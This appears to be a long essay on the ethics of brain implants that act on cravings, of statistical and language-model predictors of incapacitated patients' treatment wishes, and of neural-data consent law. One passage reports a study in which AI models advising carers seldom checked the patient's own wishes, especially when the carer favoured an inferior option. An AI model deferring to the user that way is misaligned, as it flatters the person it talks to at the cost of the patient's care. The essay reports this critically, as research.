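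After six months of stimulation, loss-of-control episodes had fallen by 80 per cent in one woman, from roughly five a week to one, and by 87 per cent in the other, from roughly four a week to one a fortnight. The second woman no longer met the criteria for binge eating disorder. The women lost 5.9 and 8.2 kilograms without being told to diet, and neither had a serious side effect.

### Four hundred activations a day

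The device stimulated about 400 times a day, almost entirely between 7 am and 10 pm, which is about once every two and a quarter minutes during those hours. That is about 2,800 activations a week, whereas the woman had four or five episodes a week at the start. Even if each of five episodes set off 20 activations, they would account for less than 4 per cent of the total. Some of the other activations may have coincided with cravings that would have passed on their own, but many probably came when she was not craving anything.

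Shivacharan and colleagues acknowledge that the slow activity was not always specific to craving. They checked stored detections for a rise in slow activity above the baseline. In the first woman, 74 per cent of detections from craving episodes showed the rise, compared with 63 per cent of detections at scheduled times of day. In the second, the figures were 77 and 46 per cent. They report both differences as statistically significant, but in a standard chi-squared test on the published counts, only the second woman's difference is significant.

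These figures correspond to likelihood ratios of about 1.2 and 1.7. If cravings are present in 5 per cent of waking moments, the probability of a craving when slow activity rises is about 6 per cent for the first woman and about 8 per cent for the second.

A poor detector can still be part of an effective treatment. The women received more than an hour of stimulation a day, which might have helped regardless of its timing. To find out, researchers would have to compare stimulation triggered by the detector with the same number of bursts at random times. In mice, continuous stimulation appeared to lose its effect while triggered stimulation did not, but the two also differ in how much stimulation the brain receives.

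The stimulation may also have reduced bingeing by improving the women's mood. The team began with electrode contacts that had lifted their mood in earlier tests, and both women binged in response to stress or sadness. If they binged less because they felt better, the device was treating their mood rather than the craving it was programmed to detect.

The trial also cannot rule out a placebo effect. The researchers did not tell the women when they would switch the device on, but both said they knew immediately, according to *With pulses to their brains, two women's binge eating went away*, a New York Times report reprinted in the NZ Herald. That could mean the treatment had a strong effect, but it also means the blinding failed.

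### Later results

Choi, Nho and colleagues (2025), in *Brain activity associated with breakthrough food preoccupation in an individual on tirzepatide*, followed the same two women for longer. They report that severe episodes of food preoccupation became less frequent and that, after months of stimulation, slow activity during the remaining episodes was no stronger than at rest. However, they analysed only recordings without stimulation. Because the device stimulates when slow activity rises, this would tend to exclude the recordings in which it was strongest.

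A third woman had the implant but received no stimulation during the study period. She was taking tirzepatide, a drug for diabetes and weight loss. In the second to fourth months after surgery, she reported five severe episodes. The device recorded four of them. Slow activity during these was no stronger than at rest, so a detector that relied on it would probably have missed them. In the next three months, the signal appeared and she reported 11 episodes. The signal rose about seven weeks before the number of episodes did.

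Choi and colleagues suggest that the signal reflects a period of increased risk. The first study had looked for craving without hunger, but they counted severe cravings whether or not the woman was hungry, because they no longer considered eating from craving and eating from hunger separate. This weakens the idea that the device can oppose a craving without affecting ordinary appetite.

The researchers had planned to treat six people, but Penn Medicine's *Tirzepatide may only temporarily suppress brain activity involved in ‘food noise’* (2025) reports that four enrolled. Results for other conditions also come from very few patients. *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (Scangos and colleagues, 2021) reported improvement in one person, as did Nho and colleagues (2024) in one person with obsessive-compulsive disorder. These cases show that the approach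 is feasible, but not how often it works. Neither study tested it on drug addiction.

### Wanting not to want

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires, such as wishing one didn't want to smoke. He compared two drug addicts with the same craving. The unwilling addict wants to act on his desire to stay clean, and feels overpowered when he takes the drug instead. The willing addict is content with his craving. An implant that suppressed the craving would help the first addict do what he wants and thwart the second, even if the same signal appeared in both brains.

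The woman in the café who orders cake and says the next morning that she wants a month without it is closer to the unwilling addict. An implant might detect her craving, but her doctors know that she wants to resist it because she told them. The device applies that instruction to every craving. If she decides to eat cake at a friend's birthday and looks forward to it, her craving matches her considered judgement, but the device will still stimulate her brain.

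Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, discusses a similar problem, in which a woman with a depression implant attends a funeral. Her sadness is appropriate, but the device tracks her brain activity and has no information about the funeral.

NeuroPace makes the implant used in Halpern's trial. Its chief medical officer, Martha Morrell, told Dana G. Smith in an article on Stanford's neuroscience website that the implant can "define normal patterns and then define deviation from normal". This approach works for seizures because patients want to be rid of them, but a person may have an unusually strong craving and not mind it.

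Frankfurt's distinction does not settle which desire should take priority. The philosopher Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire is just another desire, and has no special authority merely because it is about a desire. Such a desire may come from shame about one's weight or from other people's disapproval. The better reason to side with the woman in the café is that she considered her health, her enjoyment and her plans for the month, and can explain her conclusion.

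The two women in the trial had lived with their problem for years, but they joined through an advertisement for people who had regained weight after surgery. NZ Herald reports that neither had realised she had binge eating disorder. Before the implant operation, a psychiatrist helped each woman learn to identify episodes in which she lost control, so the researchers helped define the desire that the device would oppose. The women may still have fully shared the aim of opposing it, but losing weight and regaining control are different goals, and a treatment could achieve one without the other.

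### Agreeing in advance to be overruled

In a Ulysses contract, someone authorises others to overrule a wish she expects to have later. The name comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. Some people with bipolar disorder write a Ulysses contract to authorise treatment during a future manic episode.

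Ulysses knew the Sirens' song would change his mind, his crew could tell when it was happening, and they untied him once the ship had passed. The user of a craving implant has the same foresight if she knows her cravings well. But the implant detects them poorly, since most of its activations seem to have little to do with an episode. And she has something comparable to his release only if someone regularly asks her whether she still wants the arrangement.

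The ropes also left Ulysses free to want the Sirens and to shout about it. If the implant works as intended, the craving fades and the user doesn't have to struggle. This is gentler, but others lose a sign that she may object. Robyn Baldwin, one of the two women, said she could visit a pharmacy "and not even think about ice cream". She also came to prefer savoury food to sweet. She did not complain about this change, but it goes beyond stopping binges.

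The other woman, Lena Tolly, described the effect as "not self-control" and added, "I make better choices." She credits the device with the restraint but regards the choices as hers. Richter argues that people who cannot see themselves as the source of an action will not feel responsible for it. By that measure, Tolly kept her sense of authorship. Richter adds that people without implants often don't know what caused their behaviour either, so it would be unreasonable to demand that implant users always know.

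### If she wants the device off

Suppose a user has a craving despite the stimulation and asks to switch the device off. She agreed to the treatment for moments like this. However, she may also have a headache, feel unlike herself or have decided that she was happier before the treatment. A clinician who attributes every such request to the craving will miss these other reasons.

A delay could help distinguish some of these cases. She could agree beforehand that the device will turn off 30 minutes after she requests a pause and stay off until the next morning. If a craving prompted the request and faded within 20 minutes, she could cancel the pause before it began. If she still wanted the device off, it would turn off that evening.

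She would also need a switch that stops the stimulation immediately if it makes her ill, and she could use it during a craving too. The delay would therefore help her keep to her plan without locking her into it. Doctors probably can't justify binding her more tightly than that for binge eating. Stopping when she asks may lead to one more episode, but refusing would mean stimulating her brain after she has asked them to stop.

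A wish that lasts is harder to attribute to a craving. *Biological treatments for co-occurring eating disorders and psychological trauma* describes a trial of deep brain stimulation in 16 people with severe anorexia. Their average body mass index rose from 13.8 to 17.3 in a year, but after nine months one patient asked for her stimulator to be switched off because she found recovering from being underweight uncomfortable. Fear of gaining weight is a symptom of anorexia, so her request may have reflected her illness, but it may also have been a judgement based on her experience of the treatment. A Ulysses contract written for brief episodes would not settle which it was.

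Stimulation can affect a person's capacity to decide. Richter discusses a 62-year-old Dutch man whose implant for Parkinson's disease caused a mania that medication could not control. His doctors considered him unable to give consent with the device on, so they had to rely on what he wanted with it off. A craving implant is unlikely to make so large a difference, but doctors could still ask the user about the implant both with it on and with it off, at a calm time of day.

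Richter thinks that an advance statement can help if a patient becomes unable to decide, as in an untreatable mania. But if her personality has changed and she can still decide, he considers it far too intrusive to remove the device against her present wishes, even if she asked for this before the operation. Someone with a craving can usually still understand and answer a question, so there is also reason to doubt that an advance statement alone should keep the device on against her wishes.

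### Giving a warning instead

An implant can warn of a seizure and leave the response to its user. In a trial that began in Australia in 2010, 15 people with epilepsy received electrodes on the surface of the brain and a handheld unit whose coloured lights showed whether their risk of a seizure was low, medium or high. When the risk was high, they could take medication, put off a bath or ask someone to stay with them.

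Suppose a woman has ten seizures in 100 days, and a warning light is on for 20 of those days. Eight of her seizures occur while it is on.

| | Days | Seizures | Seizures per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light on | 20 | 8 | 0.4 |
| Light off | 80 | 2 | 0.025 |
| Without the device | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |

Without a device, she has to be careful all the time or accept the risk. The device gives her 80 days on which a seizure is a quarter as likely as usual. But at least 12 warning days pass without a seizure, and two seizures come when the device has led her to feel safer. She also has to respond to the light. Richter cites Kellmeyer and colleagues, who point out that such information gives patients more control over their seizures but requires them to act in the safest way.

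Warnings would work badly with the craving detector, because the user would receive one every two minutes and would soon ignore them or think about food all day. Asking her permission before each burst would be just as impractical. An implant that acts without asking avoids this burden, but the user may never discover its false alarms if she cannot feel the bursts. If she received 400 warnings and had no cravings, she would conclude that the detector is poor.

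Richter thinks a seizure device should intervene automatically when a decision must be made quickly, but let the patient override it when she has enough information and understands the consequences. For food cravings, if the slow signal in the woman taking tirzepatide reliably appears weeks before a relapse, a monthly report would give her and her doctor time to decide together what to do, but one case cannot establish that it does.

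### Whether constant advice reduces control

Frederic Gilbert, a philosopher who studies brain implants, argued in *A Threat to Autonomy?* (2015) that even an implant that only gives advice can reduce a person's autonomy. It monitors her all the time, and she may rely on it so heavily that she no longer trusts her own judgement. If she won't go for a walk until its light shows a low risk of seizure, the light in effect determines whether she goes, although nobody forces her to obey it.

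One reply is that epilepsy had already reduced her control. A seizure can interrupt a conversation, injure her or lead to the loss of her driving licence, and she cannot choose when it happens. The device should be compared with her life without it, and 80 days of lower risk may give her much more freedom than the light takes away. Richter's principle supports this reply, because he accepts handing tasks to an implant if it preserves or increases the patient's autonomy and if she can understand, challenge and interrupt what it does.

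*Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with six people from the Australian trial. Some felt more in control and more like themselves, and one came to regard the device as part of herself. Others were severely distressed, felt they had lost control and felt estranged from the person they had been.

Some people interviewed gained confidence from constant advice, which undermines any general claim that it reduces autonomy. The interviews also show that a patient can have better information about her seizures and still feel less in control, perhaps because the light keeps reminding her that she is ill. Six interviews cannot show how common either reaction is or what causes it. Researchers could interview patients before surgery and several times afterwards, and compare their answers with how well the device predicted their seizures. A patient who feels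 controlled by an accurate device may need counselling or the option to turn the lights off, while one who receives constant false warnings needs a better device.

The reply is weaker for an implant that acts against cravings. Binge eating also reduces control, and the two women's accounts suggest that they regained some of it. But a craving is one of the person's own desires, whereas a seizure overrides whatever she was trying to do. Even if her illness had reduced her control, some of the cravings the device opposed may not have been part of the illness.

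### What she should agree to

The consent form should state the target in terms the user can check, such as "episodes in which I eat and feel unable to stop". "Craving" is too broad if the user still wants to enjoy a birthday cake, and "abnormal brain activity" means little to them. The form should also explain how often the device will stimulate, how many activations are likely to be false alarms, and the possible changes in mood and taste. If doctors later change the trigger to include cravings that occur with hunger, as Choi and colleagues did in their analysis, they should ask for the user's consent again.

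A patient should know how to pause the device before she leaves hospital. The women in the trial used a magnet to mark their cravings, and pausing could be as simple. If there is a delay before the pause takes effect, she should choose its length and be able to change it at a calm moment. The device should record each pause so that she and her doctor can see whether she uses it mainly during cravings, but the record should not become a reason to take the option away.

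Chandra, Ramaprasad and Rangaswamy (2026), in *Ethics of brain-computer interface in mental healthcare*, recommend revisiting consent regularly because an implant can change a person's mood and identity. If these reviews were scheduled, perhaps every six months, users would be asked without having to complain first. According to Jordan News' *Pulses to their brains and two women’s binge eating went away*, a fuller reprint of the same report, the two women could have their implants removed after 12 months, and both kept them. Their decision is good evidence that they valued the treatment, but weaker evidence that the device served their original aims, because the stimulation may have changed what they wanted. At each review, the doctor could read back the aims the patient stated before surgery and ask whether she still holds them.

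Finally, the agreement should state who will pay for repairs, replacement batteries and removal, and what will happen if the manufacturer closes. NeuroVista, the company behind the Australian seizure trial, ran out of money, and the participants lost their devices. One of them, Rita Leggett, had come to feel that hers was part of her and tried to buy it, but surgeons removed it. Chandra and colleagues consider maintenance an ethical obligation because losing a working device can cause serious psychological harm. Before the first operation, a sponsor could set aside money for several years of support. If it cannot, participants need to know before surgery that they may have to give up the implant even if it works.

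## When a model of someone's wishes may stand in for their choice

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that when a key medical decision is due, a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lack the capacity to make it. Someone else has to decide for them, and ethicists have argued for almost two decades about whether a statistical model should help. Their debate is the fullest discussion of when an inferred preference may take the place of a choice, and the same arguments apply to BCIs, although the proposed models rely mostly on surveys, medical records and text rather than brain signals.

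*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped at home. Lack of oxygen severely damaged her brain, and six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and dependent on tube feeding. She had left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagreed about what she would have wanted. The usual standard in such cases is substituted judgement, which means deciding as the incapacitated patient would have decided, so her family had to predict her choice.

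### How well relatives predict

To test how well relatives can predict a patient's wishes, researchers describe a situation to the patient, such as a coma after a stroke, and ask whether she would want doctors to restart her heart. A relative separately predicts her answer. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives and 151 scenarios. The relatives were right about 68 per cent of the time. According to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, accuracy in the review was 79 per cent for decisions about the patient's current health but only 58 per cent for scenarios involving dementia.

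In the review, relatives chosen by the patient predicted her wishes no better than those appointed by law, and earlier conversations about treatment did not improve their predictions. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists two small studies from the 1990s in which relatives predicted better after discussing the patient's wishes or hearing her talk about her values.

Even the 68 per cent figure may overstate how well relatives know patients' wishes, because most patients give the same answer to some questions. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports the answers of 200 pairs to questions about stroke treatment. In one scenario, 195 of the patients wanted a clot-dissolving drug. Their relatives were right 96 per cent of the time, but a program that always answered "yes" would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time. The relatives identified only one of the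 five patients who would have refused.

Some relatives who decide for a patient don't try to predict what she would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 per cent of relatives focused more on the patient's well-being than on her preferences. Other relatives try to predict her choice but cannot entirely put their own wishes aside, as *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found with couples.

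Deciding for a loved one may also harm the person who decides. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* cites research in which a third of those who decided for a loved one in intensive care developed symptoms associated with post-traumatic stress disorder, as did nearly 82 per cent of those who made end-of-life decisions. Watching someone die is traumatic in itself, so these figures do not show how much of the distress came from deciding.

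### From group averages to a personal model

Shalowitz and colleagues tested a simple alternative. Their rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise does not. The rule used no information about the individual patient, yet it was right 78.5 per cent of the time, while relatives were right 78.4 per cent of the time in the same scenarios. These scenarios were easier than average, and many gave no probability of recovery, so the researchers had to class the descriptions as hopeful or not.

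In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version, the patient preference predictor. They would survey a large number of people about their age, religion, education, health, values and treatment preferences. A statistical model would then estimate what an incapacitated patient would probably want from the answers of people like her. Funer and Hempeler describe three roles that Rid and Wendler considered for the estimate:

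- Doctors and relatives could use it as an aid to discussion.
- As a "weak default", it would guide the decision unless a relative objected.
- As a "strong default", it would stand unless there was a compelling reason to think that it conflicted with the patient's values.

This kind of model works badly for people with unusual views. If most young women would refuse tube feeding in S's condition, it will predict that S would refuse too. Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a personalised predictor, which they call the P4. They would further train a language model on material by or about the patient, such as emails, medical records, social media posts and answers to questionnaires. Developers could give the medical material more weight by training on it more times. The predictor would estimate which treatment the patient would want, how she would want others to decide for her, and how certain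 she would be about both.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Georg Starke and colleagues tested three models using data from 1,811 people in a Swiss survey of older adults. The models predicted whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The first used demographic facts, the second added information likely to be in medical records, and the third added personal values and attitudes. The best accuracy was 70.6 per cent, on people whose data the researchers had left out of training. All three models predicted more accurately than the participants' partners did.

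The Code & Cure podcast episode *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones* puts the partners' accuracy at about 58 per cent and mentions that many of them answered "I don't know". The accuracy figure depends heavily on how researchers count those answers. If 58 of 100 partners are right, 22 are wrong and 20 don't know, accuracy is 58 per cent across all partners but 72.5 per cent among those who give an answer. Partners who don't know are often right to abstain.

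*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, tested GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model, on 50 artificial patients based on the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Given 28 of a patient's choices between treatments, GPT-4 predicted 20 others with about 70 per cent accuracy. *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, a 2026 poster by the same team, tested GPT-4 on 605 artificial patients choosing between donor kidneys. Accuracy rose from 75.5 per cent with one earlier choice to 80 per cent with five, and GPT-4's stated confidence was close to its accuracy on average. But a statistical model had generated the patients' preferences, which could not change because of fear or a conversation with a nurse, as a real patient's might.

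In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), giving language models 20 examples of a person's moral judgements about who should receive a kidney barely improved their predictions of that person's other judgements. A small neural network fitted to the same examples was right 82 per cent of the time. The examples therefore contained enough information to predict the person's judgements, but the language models did not use it reliably.

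None of these tests used a model trained on a real patient's emails and records. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues write that they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype.

### Whose reasons the prediction reflects

Suppose a predictor is used to infer that S would refuse tube feeding, on the basis that most women her age would. Some critics object that deciding for her on this basis fails to respect her even if the prediction is correct, because her age is not why she would refuse. She might have refused because her grandmother spent years in the same state. The critics think a decision on her behalf should rest on considerations she would have recognised as her own.

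Earp and colleagues reply that a personal model would draw on what the patient herself wrote and did. They also suspect a double standard. If her husband remembers her saying that she would never want a feeding tube, doctors will take this seriously even if he doesn't know why she said it. Many patients can't explain their own preferences either when a doctor asks.

The husband's evidence is better than it looks, however, because he is reporting something she said. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, bases a dilemma on this kind of evidence. If a patient's messages show what she wanted, her family can read them and doesn't need a model to imitate her. If they don't, the model relies on general patterns. It might predict that she would refuse life support because she ordered Chinese food and watched horror films, and the answer would still sound like her. Marchegiani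 would prefer software that finds the relevant passages and quotes them with their date and context, so that the family can see whether she was joking.

For a patient who wrote about her wishes, software that selects passages for her family to read is better than software that predicts her choice. But some preferences appear only as a pattern across many choices. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, the small neural network found such a pattern in 20 judgements, and a relative reading the same judgements might have missed it. Software that selects passages can also mislead by leaving some out. A sensible compromise is to show the family the patient's own statements first, and then any prediction, along with how much it depends on her data and how much on other people's. That disclosure might be uncomfortable for the Swiss models because, according to Code & Cure, demographic facts such as age and sex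 predicted people's wishes better than their values did.

### Accuracy and authority

Two people can agree about what a patient would have chosen and still disagree about what to do. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into the factual question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that others should decide the same way. A more accurate model helps answer only the factual question.

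The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock drew a related distinction, which Funer and Hempeler use against the predictors. When a patient signs an advance directive, a document with instructions for her future care, she makes a decision as well as giving evidence of what she prefers. Similarly, a pollster may be almost certain how a loyal party member will vote, but the pollster can't fill in her ballot, and her party gets one vote fewer if she stays at home.

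The best reply is that S can no longer decide for herself, so ignoring a prediction would only leave her family to decide on weaker evidence. This is right, but it justifies weighing a good prediction against a relative's guess, not against the patient's own instructions. According to Funer and Hempeler, Earp and colleagues accept this limit and agree that respecting someone's autonomy involves more than satisfying her preferences. Both sides therefore rank the patient's present choice first, her earlier instructions second and an estimate of her wishes third. If nobody can estimate her wishes, doctors and relatives should do what is best for her.

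People may also care who decides. A woman might want her husband to decide, even if a model would be right more often, because she trusts him or thinks he will need to have taken part. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8 per cent of patients still gave priority to their family's involvement after learning that relatives often don't know their wishes. If so, even a more accurate model would be the wrong way to decide for about one patient in five. Earp and colleagues propose asking people in advance whether they want a predictor, which data it may use and how much weight it should have.

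*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* found that 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for a patient supported the idea of a predictor. But a common view was that they, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision was made. Substituted judgement supports following the patient's instructions on how to decide, if the patient left any. Participants also worried that hospitals might use predictions to deny expensive care.

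### What near-perfect accuracy would change

If a predictor's accuracy rose from 70 to 99 per cent, nobody could object that it was no better than a relative, and a family might feel less guilt about following it. But it could still be biased. If a model is always right for 95 per cent of patients and right only 80 per cent of the time for a religious minority that makes up the other 5 per cent, its overall accuracy is still 99 per cent. The problem would be visible only in separate figures for the minority.

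What the model had predicted would also matter. Researchers can compare a prediction with what a healthy person says about an imagined illness, but not with what an incapacitated patient would have decided. Earp and colleagues point out that even a patient who recovers may have changed during the illness. Answers about imagined illness can also change. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained a prototype agent to make medical decisions for them. Nine revised at least one preference over five rounds of scenarios, so a model that perfectly predicted their first answers would have been wrong about some of their later ones.

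Making the model more accurate would not meet the wishes of a patient who wanted her husband to decide, and it would not justify failing to ask a patient who can answer.

### If the person cannot choose

A model's prediction is legitimate evidence of what S would want, but at 70 per cent accuracy its value is limited. Suppose she was equally likely to want to continue or stop, her husband is right 68 per cent of the time, and his errors are independent of the model's. If both predict that she would want to continue, there is about an 83 per cent chance that they are right. If the husband predicts "continue" and the model predicts "stop", the chance that she would want to stop is only about 52 per cent. The prediction can therefore reassure a family that already agrees with it, but it can hardly settle a dispute. The 83 per cent figure is also too high if both predictions are based on what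 most people want, because their errors would then not be independent.

At this level of accuracy, a prediction should be an aid to discussion. Either kind of default would leave anyone who disagreed to argue against it, and an exhausted relative might let a wrong prediction stand. The case for a default is stronger when the patient has no relatives or friends to consult, because the alternative is a guess by doctors who have never spoken to her. Even then, a doctor should be able to set the prediction aside, and withdrawing treatment should require more certainty than continuing it for another week. *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes also using predictions to judge what is best for a patient, where her likely wishes are one consideration among several.

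A patient who cannot communicate may still be able to make decisions. If the man who spelled out a request for goulash soup had also spelled out a decision about his ventilator, his doctors should have assessed that message as his own choice. A model trained on his old emails could help them judge whether the spelling was reliable, but it would be wrong to replace his message with the model's prediction of what he would have said. A patient who lacks the capacity to decide may still show fear or pleasure, and Earp and colleagues recommend taking such present attitudes into account.

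### If the person could choose but has not

Suppose Margaret, aged 84, can have surgery or physiotherapy for a painful hip. She can understand the options but hasn't yet answered. Her care home has a model that estimates a 95 per cent probability that she would choose physiotherapy, and the home books the sessions without asking her. This is substitution, because the home used the model's prediction in place of a decision that she could have made herself and hadn't delegated.

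Asking Margaret would have taken the home a few minutes. By not asking, it denied her the chance to find out how long the pain would last, hear about a neighbour's operation and perhaps surprise everyone, even if she would have chosen physiotherapy anyway. She may not have decided at all, in which case the model had no decision to predict.

Software that advises carers already tends not to ask about the patient's wishes. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) examined how AI models answered people caring for older patients. The models asked about the patient's wishes or suggested checking them in only 2.4 per cent of responses when the carer expressed no preference, and in 14.1 per cent when the carer favoured an inferior option. Some of these patients might have been unable to answer, but suggesting that the carer look for an advance directive would also have counted as checking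 their wishes.

Asking about everything would be tiresome, so Margaret may choose to let the model order her lunch. The model's accuracy affects whether she would be wise to continue the arrangement, but it could not have given the model permission to order for her. In an emergency with no time to ask, the home has to treat her much like a patient who cannot choose, and hand the decision back to her as soon as possible.

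A prediction can also help Margaret decide. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes the project as a "patient co-pilot" that helps people work out how their priorities apply to a treatment. Such a tool could show her that she turned down two earlier operations because she dreaded the anaesthetic, and prompt her to say whether she still does. She might answer that she now dreads the stairs more than the anaesthetic. It would be better to ask what she thinks before showing her any prediction, because a confident suggestion can change what people say they think.

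Earp and colleagues cite several ethicists who would use predictions to draft an advance directive, which the person could correct and approve while still well. The directive becomes Margaret's own decision if she reads the draft carefully before signing it, but it reflects little of her judgement if she rushes through 40 pages. The home could ask her to answer the most serious questions herself and use the draft for the rest.

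### If the person has chosen and the prediction differs

Suppose Margaret asks for surgery, but a decoder that reads her EEG still indicates physiotherapy. Someone might claim that the brain signal reveals her true preference and that her words reflect politeness, pressure or self-deception. People do misreport what they want. The cocaine users who said that both buttons delivered placebo still pressed one of them more, and a patient may hide a wish that embarrasses her.

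Even if a person's spoken answer is treated only as evidence of what they want, it usually outweighs a conflicting decoder output. Suppose Margaret says she wants surgery and the decoder indicates the other option. If her spoken answer reflects her decision 98 per cent of the time, the decoder is right 80 per cent of the time, their errors are independent, and the two options were equally likely beforehand, there is a 92 per cent chance that she has decided on surgery. The decoder may detect an occasional slip of the tongue, but because it was trained on what people said or did, it can't show that words are generally a worse guide.

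A better decoder would not make the claim true, because "true preference" can refer to several things. A signal might correctly show that Margaret is afraid of surgery, but she may have weighed that fear against another five years of pain and chosen surgery anyway. The fear is as real as her decision, but calling it her true preference would ignore the judgment she made after taking it into account.

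Overruling Margaret's choice for her own good would be paternalism. An open paternalist admits that she wants surgery and argues that she shouldn't have it, and she can argue back. Someone who claims to be following her true preference denies interfering at all. In 1958, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned that people who claim to know others' "real" selves can ignore what those people actually want and coerce them in the name of those selves. A brain recording would make such a claim sound more scientific, and she would find it harder to dispute.

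### Mistaken, coerced and misread choices

A stated choice can still go wrong, and a surprising prediction may be the first sign. The right response depends on the cause.

A BCI may misread Margaret's answer. If it is right only 90 per cent of the time, the same conflict leaves a 69 per cent chance that she chose surgery, which is too low to operate on. The staff should ask her again, if possible through another channel, to check the device's reading rather than her judgement.

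Margaret may be mistaken about the facts. The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought it right to seize someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because he does not want to fall into the river. Philosophers call this soft paternalism, and it justifies interfering only until the person knows the danger. If Margaret chose surgery because she believed it carried no risks, her doctor should explain the risks. If she still wants the operation, the prediction is not a reason to stop her.

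Coercion is harder to put right. Suppose a woman's son wants to save money and has pressed her to refuse surgery, although for years she told her friends that she would have it. The model's prediction of "surgery" gives the doctor a reason to speak to her alone, but it does not justify operating on her when she has just said no. If she can't speak freely that day, the doctor can treat her pain, postpone the decision and arrange for someone independent to visit her. She may have her own reasons for refusing.

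A patient whose answer differs from the model's prediction may simply have changed her mind. If the model was trained on 20 years of her opinions, its predictions will be furthest from her answers when she breaks with those opinions. Treating that difference as a symptom would be dangerous. If doctors doubt her capacity to decide, they should assess it without considering whether her answer matches the prediction. Otherwise, she could make her own decisions only when the model had predicted them.

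## Consent in law: the Emotiv judgment and the rules on neural data

Margaret's care home could have asked her what she wanted, but a company that sells headsets may never speak to its customers. They usually consent by clicking to accept its terms. The company can then record brain activity, infer something from it and act on the inference. Legislators have written most of the rules on neural data (recordings of nervous-system activity) with the recording in mind, and the best-known court case was also about recordings.

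### What Emotiv's terms took

In March 2022, Guido Girardi, a physician and former senator in Chile, received an Insight, a wireless EEG headset for consumers from the San Francisco company Emotiv. To use it, he had to open an account in Emotiv's cloud and accept the company's terms, then accept them again when he installed the software. He chose the free licence. Emotiv stored his brain recordings, but he could not export them unless he paid for a "Pro" licence.

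Emotiv also kept users' brain data for scientific and historical research after they closed their accounts. According to The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026), the privacy policy let the company share the data with third parties for purposes that Girardi had not specifically approved. José M. Muñoz, who wrote the article, contributed to a brief supporting Girardi.

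Girardi asked the courts to make Emotiv delete his data, rewrite its privacy policy and stop selling the headset in Chile until it had done so. Emotiv replied that he had expressly consented, that he could have withdrawn his consent at any time and that the risks he listed were hypothetical. It also argued that its research data was anonymous, so the recordings had become statistics and Chile's data protection law did not apply to them.

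### What the court decided

The Supreme Court of Chile (2023) ruled for Girardi on 9 August 2023, reversing a lower court. It relied partly on a 2021 constitutional amendment that requires the law to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it.

The court rejected the argument about anonymous data because Emotiv had not obtained the necessary consent before turning the recordings into research data. Chilean law requires a person's express, informed consent before they are used in scientific research. The court added that customers do not give this consent tacitly by accepting other terms when they buy a device. The consent must be specific and state the purpose of the research.

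The court ordered less than Girardi had requested. It told Emotiv to delete all the data it had stored from his use of the headset. It also told Chile's public health institute and customs authority to assess the Insight and ensure that its sale and data handling complied with the law. The court did not ban sales or dictate a new privacy policy.

The judgment is often cited as a general rule that companies need new consent for each new use of brain data. Its reasoning supports that reading, but the court applied a statute on scientific research, so it is less clear what consent a company would need to target advertisements or place orders. The court found that Emotiv had violated Girardi's rights partly because the headset was sold without a health assessment or all the necessary authorisations. Garcés Ramírez, in *Protección de datos neuronales*, notes that the ruling's innovations and omissions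 have drawn criticism and doubts.

Deletion is also harder than the order suggests. If the research copies were anonymous, Emotiv could not have identified Girardi's. And deleting someone's recordings does not change a model already trained on them. Companies have trained such models, according to an investigation by the journal Science, which Mediafax's *Dispozitivele care monitorizează creierul sunt folosite pentru antrenarea AI, fără știrea utilizatorilor* summarised in November 2026. Interaxon, which makes the Muse headband, had trained a model on about 50,000 hours of its users' recordings, although its privacy policy did not explicitly mention AI training. Emotiv acknowledged using its customers' data for a similar model. Both companies changed their policies after Science asked about them, and Emotiv's now requires users' consent for this use.

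### Four American states

Unlike the Chilean court, American legislators had to decide whether an inference drawn from a recording counts as brain data, because they had to define what they were protecting. Lewis Silkin's *Neurodata on the regulatory radar* (2026) gives four examples of states with neural data laws.

| State | In force since | What the law covers | What a company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
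| Colorado | August 2024 | Activity of the brain, spinal cord or other nerves, if the data is used or meant to be used for identification | Obtain opt-in consent |
| California | January 2025 | The same activity, without the identification requirement, but not information inferred from non-neural data | Let people limit some uses |
| Montana | October 2025 | The same activity, but not physical effects such as pupil dilation or breathing rate | Obtain express consent, and separate consent for some further uses |
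| Connecticut | July 2026 | Activity of the brain and spinal cord only | Obtain opt-in consent |

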